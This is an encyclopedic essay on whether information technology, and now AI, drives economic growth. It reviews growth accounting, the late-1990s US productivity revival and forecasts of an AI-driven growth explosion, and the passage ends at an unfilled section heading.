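# Information technology as a driver of economic growth and as a basis for forecasting a growth explosion

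## The argument from information technology to a growth explosion

In national accounts, information technology (IT) consists of computer hardware, software and communications equipment. Economists usually class it with electricity as a general-purpose technology: most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions. Some technologists and a few economists also hold that IT already drives much of the growth of rich countries and that, because computing improves so much faster than anything else, overall growth will speed up, eventually to unprecedented rates. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) labelled this hypothesis "Singularity" and built a growth model to test it. Recent versions of the argument replace computers and the internet with artificial intelligence (AI), but the reasoning is largely the same.

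### Productivity, levels and rates

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery that makes 400 loaves in 40 hours of work has a labour productivity of 10 loaves an hour. If a second oven lets the same staff make 440 loaves in the same 40 hours, the figure rises to 11.

Part of such a gain comes from having more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not account for. Suppose that in one year output grows by 3 per cent, hours worked by 1.5 per cent and the stock of capital by 3 per cent. If labour earns two thirds of all income and capital one third, hours account for 1 percentage point of output growth (two thirds of 1.5) and capital for another (one third of 3). The remaining percentage point is TFP growth, which includes the effects of better methods, inventions and measurement errors.

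A new technology can raise productivity once or keep raising it. Take an economy where output per hour grows by 2 per cent a year. A technology that makes everyone 10 per cent more productive, and takes five years to spread, has a level effect. Growth rises to nearly 4 per cent for five years and then falls back to 2 per cent, but output stays 10 per cent above its old path. A technology that permanently lifts growth from 2 to 3 per cent has a growth effect. After ten years, this too has put output about 10 per cent above the old path, so an observer can learn very little about which effect is at work from output at the end of a single decade. After 35 years, output is still 10 per cent above the old path with the level effect, but 41 per cent above it with the growth effect.

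An extra point of growth is a great deal by historical standards, but it is nowhere near a growth explosion, which means a rise of annual growth far above the historical range. One common threshold is 30 per cent a year for the world economy. Compounding makes the rates further apart than they look:

| Annual growth | Time to double | Size after 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 35 years | 2 times |
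| 5 per cent | 14 years | 5.5 times |
| 10 per cent | 7.3 years | 28 times |
| 30 per cent | 2.6 years | about 9,700 times |

Annual economic growth in the United States did not reach 30 per cent even during mobilisation for the Second World War. Output grew by 17 to 19 per cent a year from 1941 to 1943, the fastest growth since 1930 in DBnomics' *Gross domestic product*, a copy of the official annual series.

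### From faster computers to faster growth

The argument has four steps.

1. Computing improves exponentially.
2. Computing has driven much of recent economic growth.
3. The weight of computing will rise, either in the production of goods and services or in the research that yields new ideas.
4. Growth of the whole economy will therefore accelerate.

An economy's growth rate is roughly the average of the growth rates of its parts, each weighted by its share of spending. Suppose that computing makes up 5 per cent of the economy and grows by 40 per cent a year in real terms, while everything else grows by 1 per cent. The economy then grows by about 3 per cent, of which computing contributes 2 percentage points. If computing made up half of the economy, growth would exceed 20 per cent. But better computing does not by itself raise computing's share of spending. If its price falls by 30 per cent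 in a year, buyers must purchase 43 per cent more of it to spend the same amount. If they buy less than that, computing's share of spending shrinks even when the quantity grows rapidly.

Research offers a way around this. If computers do more and more of the work of finding new ideas, better computers yield more ideas, some of which improve computers, and this loop can speed up everything else too.

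Nobody seriously disputes that computing has improved. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than they had in the 1970s, but that nobody has become 100 million times more productive. The increase in transistors equals nearly 27 doublings, or about one every two years.

Whether computing has driven recent growth is harder to settle, and the answer depends on the years chosen. A crude check is to compare the growth of US gross domestic product (GDP) with its growth when computers are left out, using FRED's series *Real Gross Domestic Product Excluding Final Sales of Computers*. From 1995 to 2000 the gap was 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year. From 2002 to 2024 it never exceeded 0.2 and was mostly zero. This check covers only the production of computers in the US. The larger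 claim concerns industries that use computers, and the main evidence for it is the productivity revival that began in the mid-1990s and faded after 2004. An essay in the online magazine TCS Daily (2005) shows the risk of inferring a trend from a few good years. It cited the rise in US labour productivity growth from 1.6 per cent a year between 1960 and 1992 to 3.8 per cent between 2001 and 2004 as a reason not to project the old rate forward, but the boost was already ending when the essay appeared.

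The evidence on computing's weight in the economy is mixed. In lecture slides for the same paper, Jones plots IT's share of value added since 1985 on a scale that runs only from 3 to 4.5 per cent. He notes that computers have spread everywhere, but their prices have fallen fast enough to outweigh that spread. But firms are now spending heavily on AI. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, gives annualised rises of 37.4 per cent for investment in information processing equipment and 9.6 per cent for software. Spending on that scale could raise IT's share, but it is spending on inputs and doesn't show whether firms will get the output they hope for.

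Whether progress in computing speeds up overall growth depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, and when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Jones and Tonetti, in a 2026 model of automation, set the elasticity between tasks below 1, so even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. The tasks that have not become cheaper are then the weak links that limit output. According to a summary by Balsinde (2026) of a talk on their paper, infinite productivity in the tasks that software now performs would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent. This figure depends on an assumption about substitution, and someone who expects machines to take over the weak links too has no reason to accept it as a limit on how much AI could raise GDP. Nordhaus also treats substitutability as the key question. US productivity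 figures since 2020 provide a more direct test of whether growth has begun to accelerate.

### Kurzweil's forecast and its record

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on text and speech recognition, was among the first to quantify the argument. His record matters partly because leading AI entrepreneurs cite him as an influence, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, reconstructs his reasoning from his later books. On this account, income grows mainly because of labour productivity, which grows mainly because technology improves. An AI able to match people at any cognitive task (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) could do AI research and so improve itself, and technology would then improve faster and faster.

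In January 2001 Kurzweil wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the US economy "wants" to grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year, the rate he said the Federal Reserve considered the safe limit. He also expected the underlying growth rate to keep doubling about every decade. Taken literally, this implies a growth explosion, since growth of 3.5 per cent in 2001 would rise to 7 per cent in 2011 and 14 per cent in 2021, and would pass 30 per cent around 2032. His evidence came mostly from a few years of strong growth. Labour productivity had grown by 1.6 per cent a year until 1994 and by 2.4 per cent after that, and in one quarter of 2000 it grew by 5.3 per cent. GDP growth did exceed 3.5 per cent in every year from 1996 to 2000.

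US growth then fell short of Kurzweil's forecast. According to figures available in September 2025, it averaged 2.2 per cent a year from 2002 to 2024. It exceeded the minimum he had forecast only in 2004, at 3.8 per cent, and 2021, at 6.2 per cent, and equalled it in 2005. The Foundation for American Innovation attributes the 2004 figure to the start of the housing bubble and the 2021 figure to the rebound from the pandemic. Kurzweil had also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but output fell by 2.6 per cent in 2009. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, reported growth of 2.1 per cent for 2025.

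Growth rose from an annual rate of 2.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 4.3 per cent in the third, the latest quarter, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But single quarters above 3.5 per cent are common in ordinary times, and Kurzweil's forecast was for whole years.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil conceded that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s, though he attributed much of the puzzle to free digital products that GDP does not count. Computing improved enormously over the same period, as he had predicted, but without the effect on GDP that he expected, so the weak point in his argument must lie in the steps from better computing to GDP growth.

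### What forecasters expect now

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Tom Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts of AI's effect on growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. The forecasts use different measures (TFP, labour productivity, US or world output), so they are only roughly comparable, but these differences don't explain so large a gap.

The lowest estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and Nobel laureate. He assumes that about 20 per cent of tasks in the US economy are exposed to AI, and that firms can profitably automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Firms save 27 per cent of the labour cost on each automated task, but labour is only part of the cost of production, so TFP is at most 0.71 per cent higher after ten years, which is a small level effect. The inputs come from studies published in 2023 and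 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since, but Acemoglu's estimate has hardly changed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports Acemoglu's current estimate as about 0.55 per cent for TFP, with roughly 5 per cent of tasks automated.

Other forecasters of modest gains include the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. The bank Goldman Sachs expects more. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek sketch a scenario in which AI raises both the level of output and its growth rate. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive, and cognitive work is 60 per cent of the economy, output gets a one-time rise of 18 per cent. If those workers also innovate faster, annual growth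 rises permanently by one percentage point. With both effects, output nearly doubles in 20 years, compared with a rise of about a third without AI.

Forecasts of double-digit growth assume instead that machines will do nearly all work. Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume full automation within 20 years and calculate the consequences. The research group Epoch's GATE model, in which investment in computing power leads to automation, produces growth of 30 per cent. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not personally expect such a rate in the United States within ten years. *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk by the economist Nick Bloom, includes Amodei's projection. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also expects double-digit growth. Elon Musk's forecast, which the Foundation for American Innovation quoted in January 2026, is the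 boldest and has the nearest deadline.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | June 2026 | GDP up 1 to 1.5 per cent in total over ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | September 2025 | GDP up 1.5 per cent in total by 2035 |
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | Labour productivity growth up about 1.5 points a year for ten years after wide adoption |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | May 2023 | 18 per cent over ten years, plus a lasting point a year |
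| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | About 18 per cent a year, given full automation within 20 years |
| Amodei | 2026 | 10 to 20 per cent a year |
| Epoch | March 2025 | World growth of 30 per cent a year by 2035 |
| Musk | By January 2026 | Double digits within 12 to 18 months; triple digits possible within about five years |

Musk's first deadline is the middle of 2027. The Foundation for American Innovation fitted a simple statistical model to recent US growth to see what would count as a break from trend. Even one quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 per cent would be well outside the model's range. A quarter at 5 per cent would not, so the growth of about 5 per cent that one OpenAI employee predicts for 2027 would be little evidence of a break from trend.

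The camps disagree largely about how many tasks AI will take over and how soon. Acemoglu accepts that something close to AGI could bring huge gains but doubts that it is near. People who take powerful AI seriously also disagree about the economics. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, forecasts at least 30 per cent by the same year, on the grounds that automation will come earlier and the remaining bottlenecks will limit growth less than Jones assumes.

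### A century and a half at 2 per cent

All of these forecasters have to account for the steady growth of income per person in the United States, which has averaged about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. At that pace, income rises nearly twentyfold over the period. Those years included the arrival of electric light and power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor, the personal computer and the internet, but as Jones observes, none of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) asks whether someone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing was about to become would have predicted another half-century of 2 per cent growth.

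Jones suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, each taking over as the gains from the last ran out, and that AI may be the next such invention. If so, a technology can transform daily life without changing the growth rate.

The trend could still change, however. In Bloom's account, productivity growth was close to zero until around 1800, and some forecasters base their case for a growth explosion on that longer history of acceleration. Growth has also varied around the average. Bloom puts productivity growth at a peak of around 4 per cent in the 1960s and at roughly 1 per cent now. Every earlier wave of automation left people with a large share of the work, including most of the inventing. Jones regards acceleration as distinctly possible if machines can do that work too, but he expects it to be slow, because the large gains arrive only once machines have taken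 over the vast majority of the weak links.

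## How economists measure what information technology adds to growth

To assess the claim that computing has driven much of recent growth, economists use growth accounting, which Robert Solow of MIT pioneered in 1957. It divides output growth among labour, capital and total factor productivity (TFP). To find IT's contribution, economists count IT separately from other capital.

### The equation

A standard version comes from two economists at the Federal Reserve, Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*. With all IT capital grouped together, it reads:

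> Growth of output per hour = (IT's income share × growth of IT capital per hour) + (other capital's income share × growth of other capital per hour) + (labour's income share × growth of labour quality) + TFP growth

The two capital terms measure capital deepening, a rise in the capital available per hour worked. Each income share is the fraction of all income that goes to that input, and the three shares add up to 1. Labour quality rises when work shifts towards people who earn more. To measure this, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the official US productivity figures, sorts hours by age, education and sex and weights each group by its share of the wage bill. TFP growth is whatever remains. The BLS still uses this method. For private business in 2025, it reports output growth of 2.6 per cent, combined input growth of 1.7 per cent and TFP growth of 0.8 per cent (the figures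 are rounded).

Suppose that IT capital earns 2 per cent of all income and grows 20 percentage points a year faster than hours worked. It then adds 0.4 percentage points (2 per cent of 20) to the annual growth of labour productivity. Changing either number changes the result in proportion:

| IT's share of income | IT capital grows 5 points faster than hours | 20 points faster | 40 points faster |
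|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 0.03 points | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 2 per cent | 0.1 points | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 per cent | 0.25 points | 1 point | 2 points |

Rapid growth in IT capital therefore adds little while its share of income is tiny. Other capital, with an income share of about 30 per cent, would add 0.6 percentage points if it grew only 2 points faster than hours worked. IT capital growing 40 points faster than hours would need a 25 per cent share of income to add 10 points a year.

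### Why a computer must earn so much

Most firms own their computers, so economists cannot observe a rent that would show what the computers earn. They instead estimate the rent that would just make ownership worthwhile. This rent has to cover the net return the firm could get on any other asset, plus the value the computer loses as it ages and as new ones get cheaper.

For a personal computer in 1997, Oliner and Sichel put these at about 4, 30 and 34 per cent of its value, or 68 per cent in all. A firm with $1,000 worth of computers therefore had to earn $680 a year from them to do as well as it would have done with a building. Multiplying this gross return by the value of the stock gives the income computers earn, and dividing that by total income gives their share. A stock worth 3 per cent of a year's output that earns 68 per cent has an income share of about 2 per cent, as in the example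 above.

Economists assume that every kind of asset earns the same net return, because if computers earned more than lorries, firms would buy more computers and fewer lorries until the difference disappeared. They choose the net return that makes the estimated incomes of all assets add up to the capital income in the official figures. Oliner and Sichel's earlier paper, *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994), shows how far gross returns can still differ. From 1970 to 1992, computers had to earn a gross return of 36.6 per cent a year to earn 12.3 per cent net, while other business equipment and structures needed only 15.4 per cent gross to earn the same net return.

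A dollar of computers therefore counts for more in the calculation than a dollar of buildings, and a shift of investment towards IT raises capital input even if the total stock grows no faster. In *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, the Harvard economist Dale Jorgenson attributes just under 20 per cent of the growth of US capital input from 1948 to 1995 to such shifts.

### How better chips become measured output

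If this year's $1,000 computer does twice the work of last year's, the buyer gets twice as much computing for the same money. Statisticians account for this with quality-adjusted price indexes, which track the price of a given level of performance. In this example the index falls by half, so dividing spending by the index doubles measured investment, even though the number of machines is the same.

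Jorgenson's *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* describes two ways to build such an index. A matched-model index compares the prices of an identical product at two dates. Its known weakness is that it captures the better value of a new model only if that model's arrival pushes down the prices of the old ones. A hedonic index uses a statistical estimate of how price depends on features such as speed and memory to calculate the price change with those features held fixed.

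In 1985, the US national accounts began using a quality-adjusted price index for computers, developed with IBM. Edward Denison, a former head of those accounts, attacked the change and wanted to adjust investment spending for inflation with a price index for consumer goods instead. Jorgenson replies that this would seriously understate GDP growth. On his figures, the quality-adjusted price of computers fell by 17.1 per cent a year from 1959 to 1995, so the choice of index greatly affects measured growth.

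The quality adjustment was also incomplete. When Jorgenson wrote in the early 2000s, the official price of software that firms wrote for themselves followed programmers' wages, which assumes that programmers never become more productive. Much communications equipment had no quality adjustment either. Both gaps probably made IT capital appear to grow more slowly than it did.

Growth accounting uses the computing capacity of machines, rather than their market value, to measure how fast computer capital grows. Oliner and Sichel (2000) illustrate the difference with a firm that has one new Pentium computer and two three-year-old 486s, each half as powerful as the Pentium. All three machines last four years. If the 486s still work as well as when they were new, the firm has the computing capacity of two Pentiums. But the 486s have only a year of service left, so the three machines are worth only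 about as much as one and a quarter Pentiums.

Quality adjustment can also distort measures of how important computers are. In 1993 they made up 17.8 per cent of US business investment in equipment and structures at 1987 prices, but 7.6 per cent of what firms spent. Computers had become much cheaper since 1987, so valuing them at that year's prices inflated their share. Oliner and Sichel point out that one can get almost any share by choosing a suitable base year, which is why growth accounting uses weights based on current-dollar values.

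### Making IT and using it

Both producing IT and using it can raise labour productivity, but the gains appear in different terms of the equation. When a chip factory gets more chips from the same workers and machines, TFP rises in that industry, and in the whole economy in proportion to the industry's size. When an insurance company gives its clerks more computers, the gain appears as capital deepening. Using IT raises TFP only if there are spillovers, which are benefits that the equipment's owner does not capture.

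Economists can use falling prices to measure the production channel. If chip makers pay much the same for labour and materials as everyone else, but the price of chips falls by 30 per cent a year relative to other prices, chip makers must be getting more efficient at about that pace or they would go out of business. A computer industry that makes up 1 per cent of the economy and has TFP growth of 25 per cent a year adds 0.25 percentage points to national TFP growth.

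Prices can also fall because demand is weak and profits are shrinking. To check whether this explained the especially fast fall in chip prices in the late 1990s, Oliner and Sichel looked at the profits of Intel, the largest chip maker. Its net profit margin averaged 25 per cent in 1996–99, up from 20 per cent in 1990–95. They acknowledge that one company's margin is limited evidence, but the increase supports efficiency as the explanation.

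The "contribution" of IT that often appears in news about GDP differs from both channels. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product* gives 0.37 percentage points for information processing equipment in 2025, up from 0.09 in 2024. That figure counts purchases of new equipment as part of total spending, including imports, which the accounts subtract under another heading. An investment boom can raise it immediately, even if the equipment never proves useful. Growth accounting instead measures what the whole stock of equipment, old and new, adds to production.

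### Solow's remark and the 1994 answer

The best-known line in the debate comes from Solow (1987), *We'd Better Watch Out*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Solow was reviewing a book on American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman for the *New York Times Book Review*. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing, but said they did not need to show a break in productivity growth. Solow called this a cop-out. Productivity growth had slowed everywhere during the supposed revolution, even in Japan, and he thought everyone was somewhat embarrassed by it.

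Oliner and Sichel answered in 1994 that there was not much of a puzzle, because computers were not everywhere in the sense that matters for growth. Their estimates for US private business outside farming, where output grew by 2.77 per cent a year from 1970 to 1992, were:

| Source of growth, 1970–92 | Share of income | Annual growth of the input | Contribution to output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
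| Computer hardware | 0.6 per cent | 27.6 per cent | 0.16 points |
| Other capital | 29.1 per cent | 3.4 per cent | 1.00 points |
| Hours worked | 70.3 per cent | 1.4 per cent | 0.95 points |
| TFP | | | 0.67 points |

These are contributions to total output, but subtracting the growth of hours worked hardly changes the figure for computers. As late as 1993, computers were only 2 per cent of the value of the business capital stock, compared with about 18 per cent for railways in 1890. They were too small an input to offset the slowdown in productivity growth of about one and a half percentage points in the early 1970s.

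Computers might be worth more than the standard method assumes, so Oliner and Sichel also tried several assumptions that would raise their estimated contribution to growth. In one, investment benefits other firms so much that the investor's own gross return is only 30 per cent of the total. The contribution of computers then doubles to 0.32 points. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, using another organisation's survey data on 367 firms, had estimated a gross return on computers of 81 per cent, which implies a contribution of 0.35 points a year for 1987–91.

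Another estimate started from wages. Alan Krueger had found that people who used computers at work earned 10 to 15 per cent more than others. The share of workers who used computers at work rose by 12.8 percentage points between 1984 and 1989. If computers raised their users' productivity by the full 15 per cent, this increase added 1.92 per cent to output over five years, or 0.38 percentage points a year. That is probably too high, since it attributes to the computer the effects of users' own skills and training.

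Widening the definition of IT makes a bigger difference. With software and computer staff included, IT contributed 0.40 points a year to growth in 1987–93. With communications and other information equipment also included, it contributed 0.50 points a year in 1987–92. Half a point is substantial when output is growing by 2 or 3 per cent. Discussing the paper, Nordhaus noted that it was larger than the estimated effect of any usual explanation for the productivity slowdown, such as oil prices or regulation. The 1994 answer is therefore convincing for hardware, but less so for IT as a whole.

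Even the small figure for hardware overstates the gain in living standards, because so much of the income computers generate goes to replacing them. Oliner and Sichel imagine a machine that produces $6 trillion of output a year, wears out within the year and costs $6 trillion to replace. It would have doubled the US economy of the time without leaving anything extra to consume. After subtracting depreciation, they estimate that computers contributed 0.06 percentage points a year to growth in 1970–92.

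Their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hardware to add 0.13 to 0.26 percentage points a year to growth by 2003 if it continued to earn normal returns, but by their own later estimate it was already adding about 0.6 points in 1996–99. The method divides up past growth, and the accuracy of a forecast made with it depends on guesses about future shares and growth rates.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

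Growth accounting assumes that computers earn a competitive return, so it cannot test whether they do. If a firm buys computers that nobody uses, the method still counts a normal return on them, and the waste shows up as lower TFP. If computers earn more than other assets, the extra return is also counted in TFP. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's estimate of an 81 per cent return suggests that computers do earn more, but its margin of error runs from about 40 to about 120 per cent, so the true return could be close to the normal one.

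Michael Kiley, also at the Federal Reserve, estimated that computers had reduced growth since the mid-1970s, because he assumed that installing new ones disrupts a firm's other work. Oliner and Sichel object that, under his model, training and support costs should drop sharply once the investment boom ends, whereas even mature computer systems need constant attention.

The contribution of computers can also differ from the growth they caused, because without them firms would have bought more of other things, such as filing cabinets and typewriters. Between the 1970s and 1980–92, the contribution of computers to annual growth rose by 0.12 percentage points, while that of other capital fell by 0.30. If computers displaced some of that other capital, growth without them would have been lower by less than 0.16 points. The equation also counts the additional computers firms bought but doesn't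 explain the technical progress that made them worth buying.

In a comment on the 1994 paper, the economist Jack Triplett doubted that it had dealt with Solow's puzzle at all. He argued that if computers are a sign that people are finding new ways of doing things, TFP should have grown faster, and the small share of computers in the capital stock does not explain why it didn't. Oliner replied that the paper's generous alternatives already moved a good deal of growth from TFP to computers, and that the amounts were still small. His reply covers returns on the computers themselves, if they are of the size he assumed, but not inventions that computers make possible elsewhere.

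TFP is a poor measure of such inventions because it also reflects many other changes. Reed College's *Case of the Day* explains that it rises when larger firms produce more cheaply or when workers move from farms to more productive jobs in cities. Unrecorded investment in training and reorganisation can also distort it. Growth accounting is therefore of limited use in assessing the part of the explosion argument that relies on research, because if better computers led to more discoveries, the gains could appear in TFP with nothing to link them to computers.

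## The productivity revival of 1995 to 2004

The strongest evidence that IT can speed up a whole economy comes from the United States in the decade after 1995. Output per hour in private business outside farming had grown by about 1.5 per cent a year since 1973. From 1995 to 2000 it grew by 2.5 per cent a year, and from 2000 to 2006 by nearly 2.9 per cent, according to Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*. (Kevin Stiroh, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had also worked with Jorgenson.)

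IT investment also boomed in these years. Oliner and Sichel noted in 2000 that firms had more than quadrupled their real purchases of computers since 1995. The timing suggests a link, but a strong economy could have raised both investment and productivity. Economists therefore tried to trace how IT investment might have raised productivity.

### From faster chips to more output per hour

Until the mid-1990s, semiconductor manufacturers brought out a new generation of chips about every three years. In 1995 they moved to a two-year cycle, and quality-adjusted chip prices began to fall much faster. Jorgenson attributes the shorter cycle to fiercer competition, but adds that no existing model of the chip market explains it.

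Chips make up less than half the cost of a computer, so computer prices fell more slowly than chip prices, but they followed the same pattern. On Jorgenson's index, an amount of computing that cost $1,410 in 1995 cost $390 in 1999. The index's annual rate of decline doubled, from 15.8 per cent in 1990–95 to 32.1 per cent in 1995–99. These are logarithmic rates, equivalent to ordinary declines of about 15 and 27 per cent a year.

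Buyers responded by purchasing far more computing. Between 1995 and 1999 the quantity of computers in US output rose almost fivefold, but falling prices limited the rise in their value to 31 per cent, from $70.5 billion to $92.4 billion. The economy as a whole grew by 26 per cent in current dollars, so even in the best years for computing, the share of computers in output rose only from 0.90 to 0.94 per cent. Software prices, however, fell slowly, and the value of software more than doubled, which helped to lift the share of IT as a whole from 5.2 to 6.4 per cent in Jorgenson's accounts.

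Offices, shops and factories then put the equipment to use. The services that the economy drew from IT capital grew by 11.5 per cent a year in 1990–95 and by 19.4 per cent a year in 1995–99. Oliner and Sichel estimated that the stock of business computers alone grew by 17.5 per cent a year in 1991–95 and by 36 per cent a year in 1996–99, while the share of income attributable to computers rose from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent. Together these changes raised computers' contribution to annual output growth from about a quarter of a percentage point to 0.6 points.

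Economists largely agree on the steps up to this point, but they disagree about the last one, in which more IT capital raises output per hour in the industries that bought it.

### How much of the speed-up IT explains

In their 2000 paper, Oliner and Sichel report that annual labour productivity growth rose from 1.61 per cent in 1991–95 to 2.66 per cent in 1996–99, an increase of 1.05 percentage points. They attribute 0.46 points of this to increased IT capital per hour worked and 0.26 points to faster TFP growth in making computers and their chips. Together these account for about two thirds of the increase.

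Most of the remainder is TFP growth in the rest of the economy, which contributed 0.32 points. Chips for products other than computers contributed 0.11 points and other kinds of capital 0.04, while slower improvement in labour quality took away 0.13.

Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Stiroh also find that IT played a large part in the speed-up, as Oliner and colleagues note. Jorgenson's group uses broader accounts of the economy, which include the services of owner-occupied homes and of durable goods such as cars. In Jorgenson's earlier figures, which run to 1999, capital input added nearly one percentage point more to annual growth after 1995 than before, and IT accounted for more than half of that increase.

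Estimates for the production of IT are less certain than those for its use, because economists infer them from prices. Oliner and Sichel estimated that TFP growth in chip making rose from 22.7 to 45 per cent a year, and their check on Intel's profits suggested that this reflected real efficiency gains. But Oliner, Sichel and Ana Aizcorbe later found that chip makers' mark-ups narrowed between 1995 and 2001, so part of the faster fall in prices came from thinner margins rather than better technology.

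Estimates of the contribution from using computers also varied. For 1996–98, Karl Whelan of the Federal Reserve put the contribution of computer hardware to annual output growth at 0.82 percentage points, Oliner and Sichel at 0.58, and Jorgenson and Stiroh at 0.36. Whelan's figure is high because he treats most computers as fully productive until their owners scrap them, which makes his stock of computers about a third larger than Oliner and Sichel's. Jorgenson and Stiroh's figure is low partly because business computers are a smaller part of the wider economy they measure, and partly because they assume that new equipment starts to contribute only after a lag. All three estimates are more than double the figure for the preceding period, so the surge does not depend on these choices.

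With seven more years of data, Oliner and colleagues found an even larger role for IT in the late 1990s. The table below compares their estimates with the earlier one and with that of Robert Gordon, a Northwestern University economist and the best-known sceptic, who tried to remove the effect of the economic boom. All figures are percentage points of annual labour productivity growth in US private business outside farming.

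| Estimate | Years compared | Change in growth | From using IT | From making IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliner and Sichel | 1996–99 with 1991–95 | 1.05 | 0.46 | 0.26 (computers and their chips) |
| Gordon, revised | Late 1995 to autumn 1999 with 1972–95 | 0.5 (trend only) | At most 0.2 | 0.3 (computers) |
| Oliner and colleagues | 1995–2000 with 1973–95 | 1.04 | 0.63 | 0.47 (all IT and chips) |
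| Oliner and colleagues | 2000–06 with 1995–2000 | 0.35 | −0.48 | −0.24 (all IT and chips) |

On the 2007 figures, IT added 1.84 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in 1995–2000, up from 0.74 points in 1973–95. This increase was slightly larger than the whole speed-up in productivity growth in the late 1990s, because the contribution of other capital fell. A contribution of 1.84 points is very large for one group of products, but it is less than a tenth of what a growth rate of 30 per cent would require, and it came when chip prices were falling unusually fast.

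The internet contributed little to the revival at this stage. Oliner and Sichel took a generous estimate of online sales in 1999, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online saved a tenth of the cost. The saving comes to $15 billion, or 0.2 per cent of nonfarm business output. Spread over four years, that adds well under 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

### Whether the gains spread beyond computer making

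Gordon accepted that computer makers had become vastly more productive, but first argued in 1999 that other industries had not. Labour productivity in computer manufacturing grew by 25.1 per cent a year from 1972 to 1995 and by 35.1 per cent a year from late 1995 to autumn 1999, while the industry's share of business output rose from 0.9 to 1.5 per cent. Its contribution to overall productivity growth therefore rose by 0.3 percentage points, from 0.23 to 0.53. After allowing for the business cycle and for changes in how statisticians measured prices, Gordon estimated that trend productivity growth had also risen by 0.3 points. By this estimate, computer manufacturing accounted for the whole acceleration, and the billions that other industries had spent on computers had added nothing to the trend.

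The national accounts were revised soon afterwards. When Gordon redid the calculation with the new data, he found that the trend had accelerated by 0.5 points, which left 0.2 for the rest of the economy. As Oliner and Sichel point out, his original conclusion no longer held. But in 2000 Gordon still argued that the revival was partly cyclical and that the lasting gains were concentrated in computers and other durable goods.

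The cyclical argument is reasonable, because firms work their staff and machines harder in a boom, which raises output per hour for a while without any improvement in technology. In 2000, Oliner and Sichel did not try to separate trend from cycle, which they thought was especially hard to do in the middle of an expansion. The 2007 paper did adjust for the cycle, using changes in the length of the working week to indicate how hard firms were using their workers and equipment. Harder use accounts for 0.16 percentage points of the speed-up after 1995. But firms also lost output while they installed so much new equipment, which reduced measured growth by almost the same amount.

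The estimate of installation costs is uncertain, and Robert Hall of Stanford could not rule out that they are zero. If they are, the cycle explains about 0.16 points of the 1.04-point speed-up, still much less than Gordon supposed. But the working week is an imperfect measure of effort, and a boom may raise productivity in ways it misses.

Economists used industry-level data to find out whether the gains were confined to computers and other durables. Stiroh (2001), in *Is IT Driving the U.S. Productivity Revival?*, explains that the answer also matters for the future, because if a single industry had produced all the gains, a slowdown there could have ended the revival. He found that the gains were widespread and linked to the use of IT. In a companion paper, *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (2001), he reports that the industries that used IT most intensively had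 significantly larger gains than others.

Oliner and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer data on sixty industries. They set aside the four that produce IT, such as computer manufacturing and software publishing, and divided the rest by the share of their capital income that came from IT in 1995. They classified the 26 industries above the median as IT-using. Measured by total output per hour, these industries contributed 0.71 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 1988–95 and 1.99 points in 1995–2000. The contribution of the IT producers rose from 0.33 to 0.50 points, while that of the thirty remaining industries fell from 0.75 to 0.61. On this evidence, IT-using industries contributed more to the acceleration in productivity growth in the late 1990s than IT producers did.

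The pattern also holds over a longer period. From 1988–95 to 1995–2005, productivity growth rose by 1.5 to 2 percentage points more in industries with above-median IT shares than in the others. The result is weaker for the late 1990s alone when the calculation uses value added (output minus purchased materials and services). IT also explains only a small part of the differences between industries. Industries that buy a lot of IT may differ in other ways, such as having better management, so Oliner and colleagues credit the gains to IT investment and everything that accompanies it.

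Industry evidence therefore contradicts Gordon's claim that computer users gained nothing, but it does not show how much of their gain came from computers. Barry Bosworth and Jack Triplett, and the McKinsey Global Institute, examined similar evidence and assigned IT a smaller role.

### Shops and warehouses

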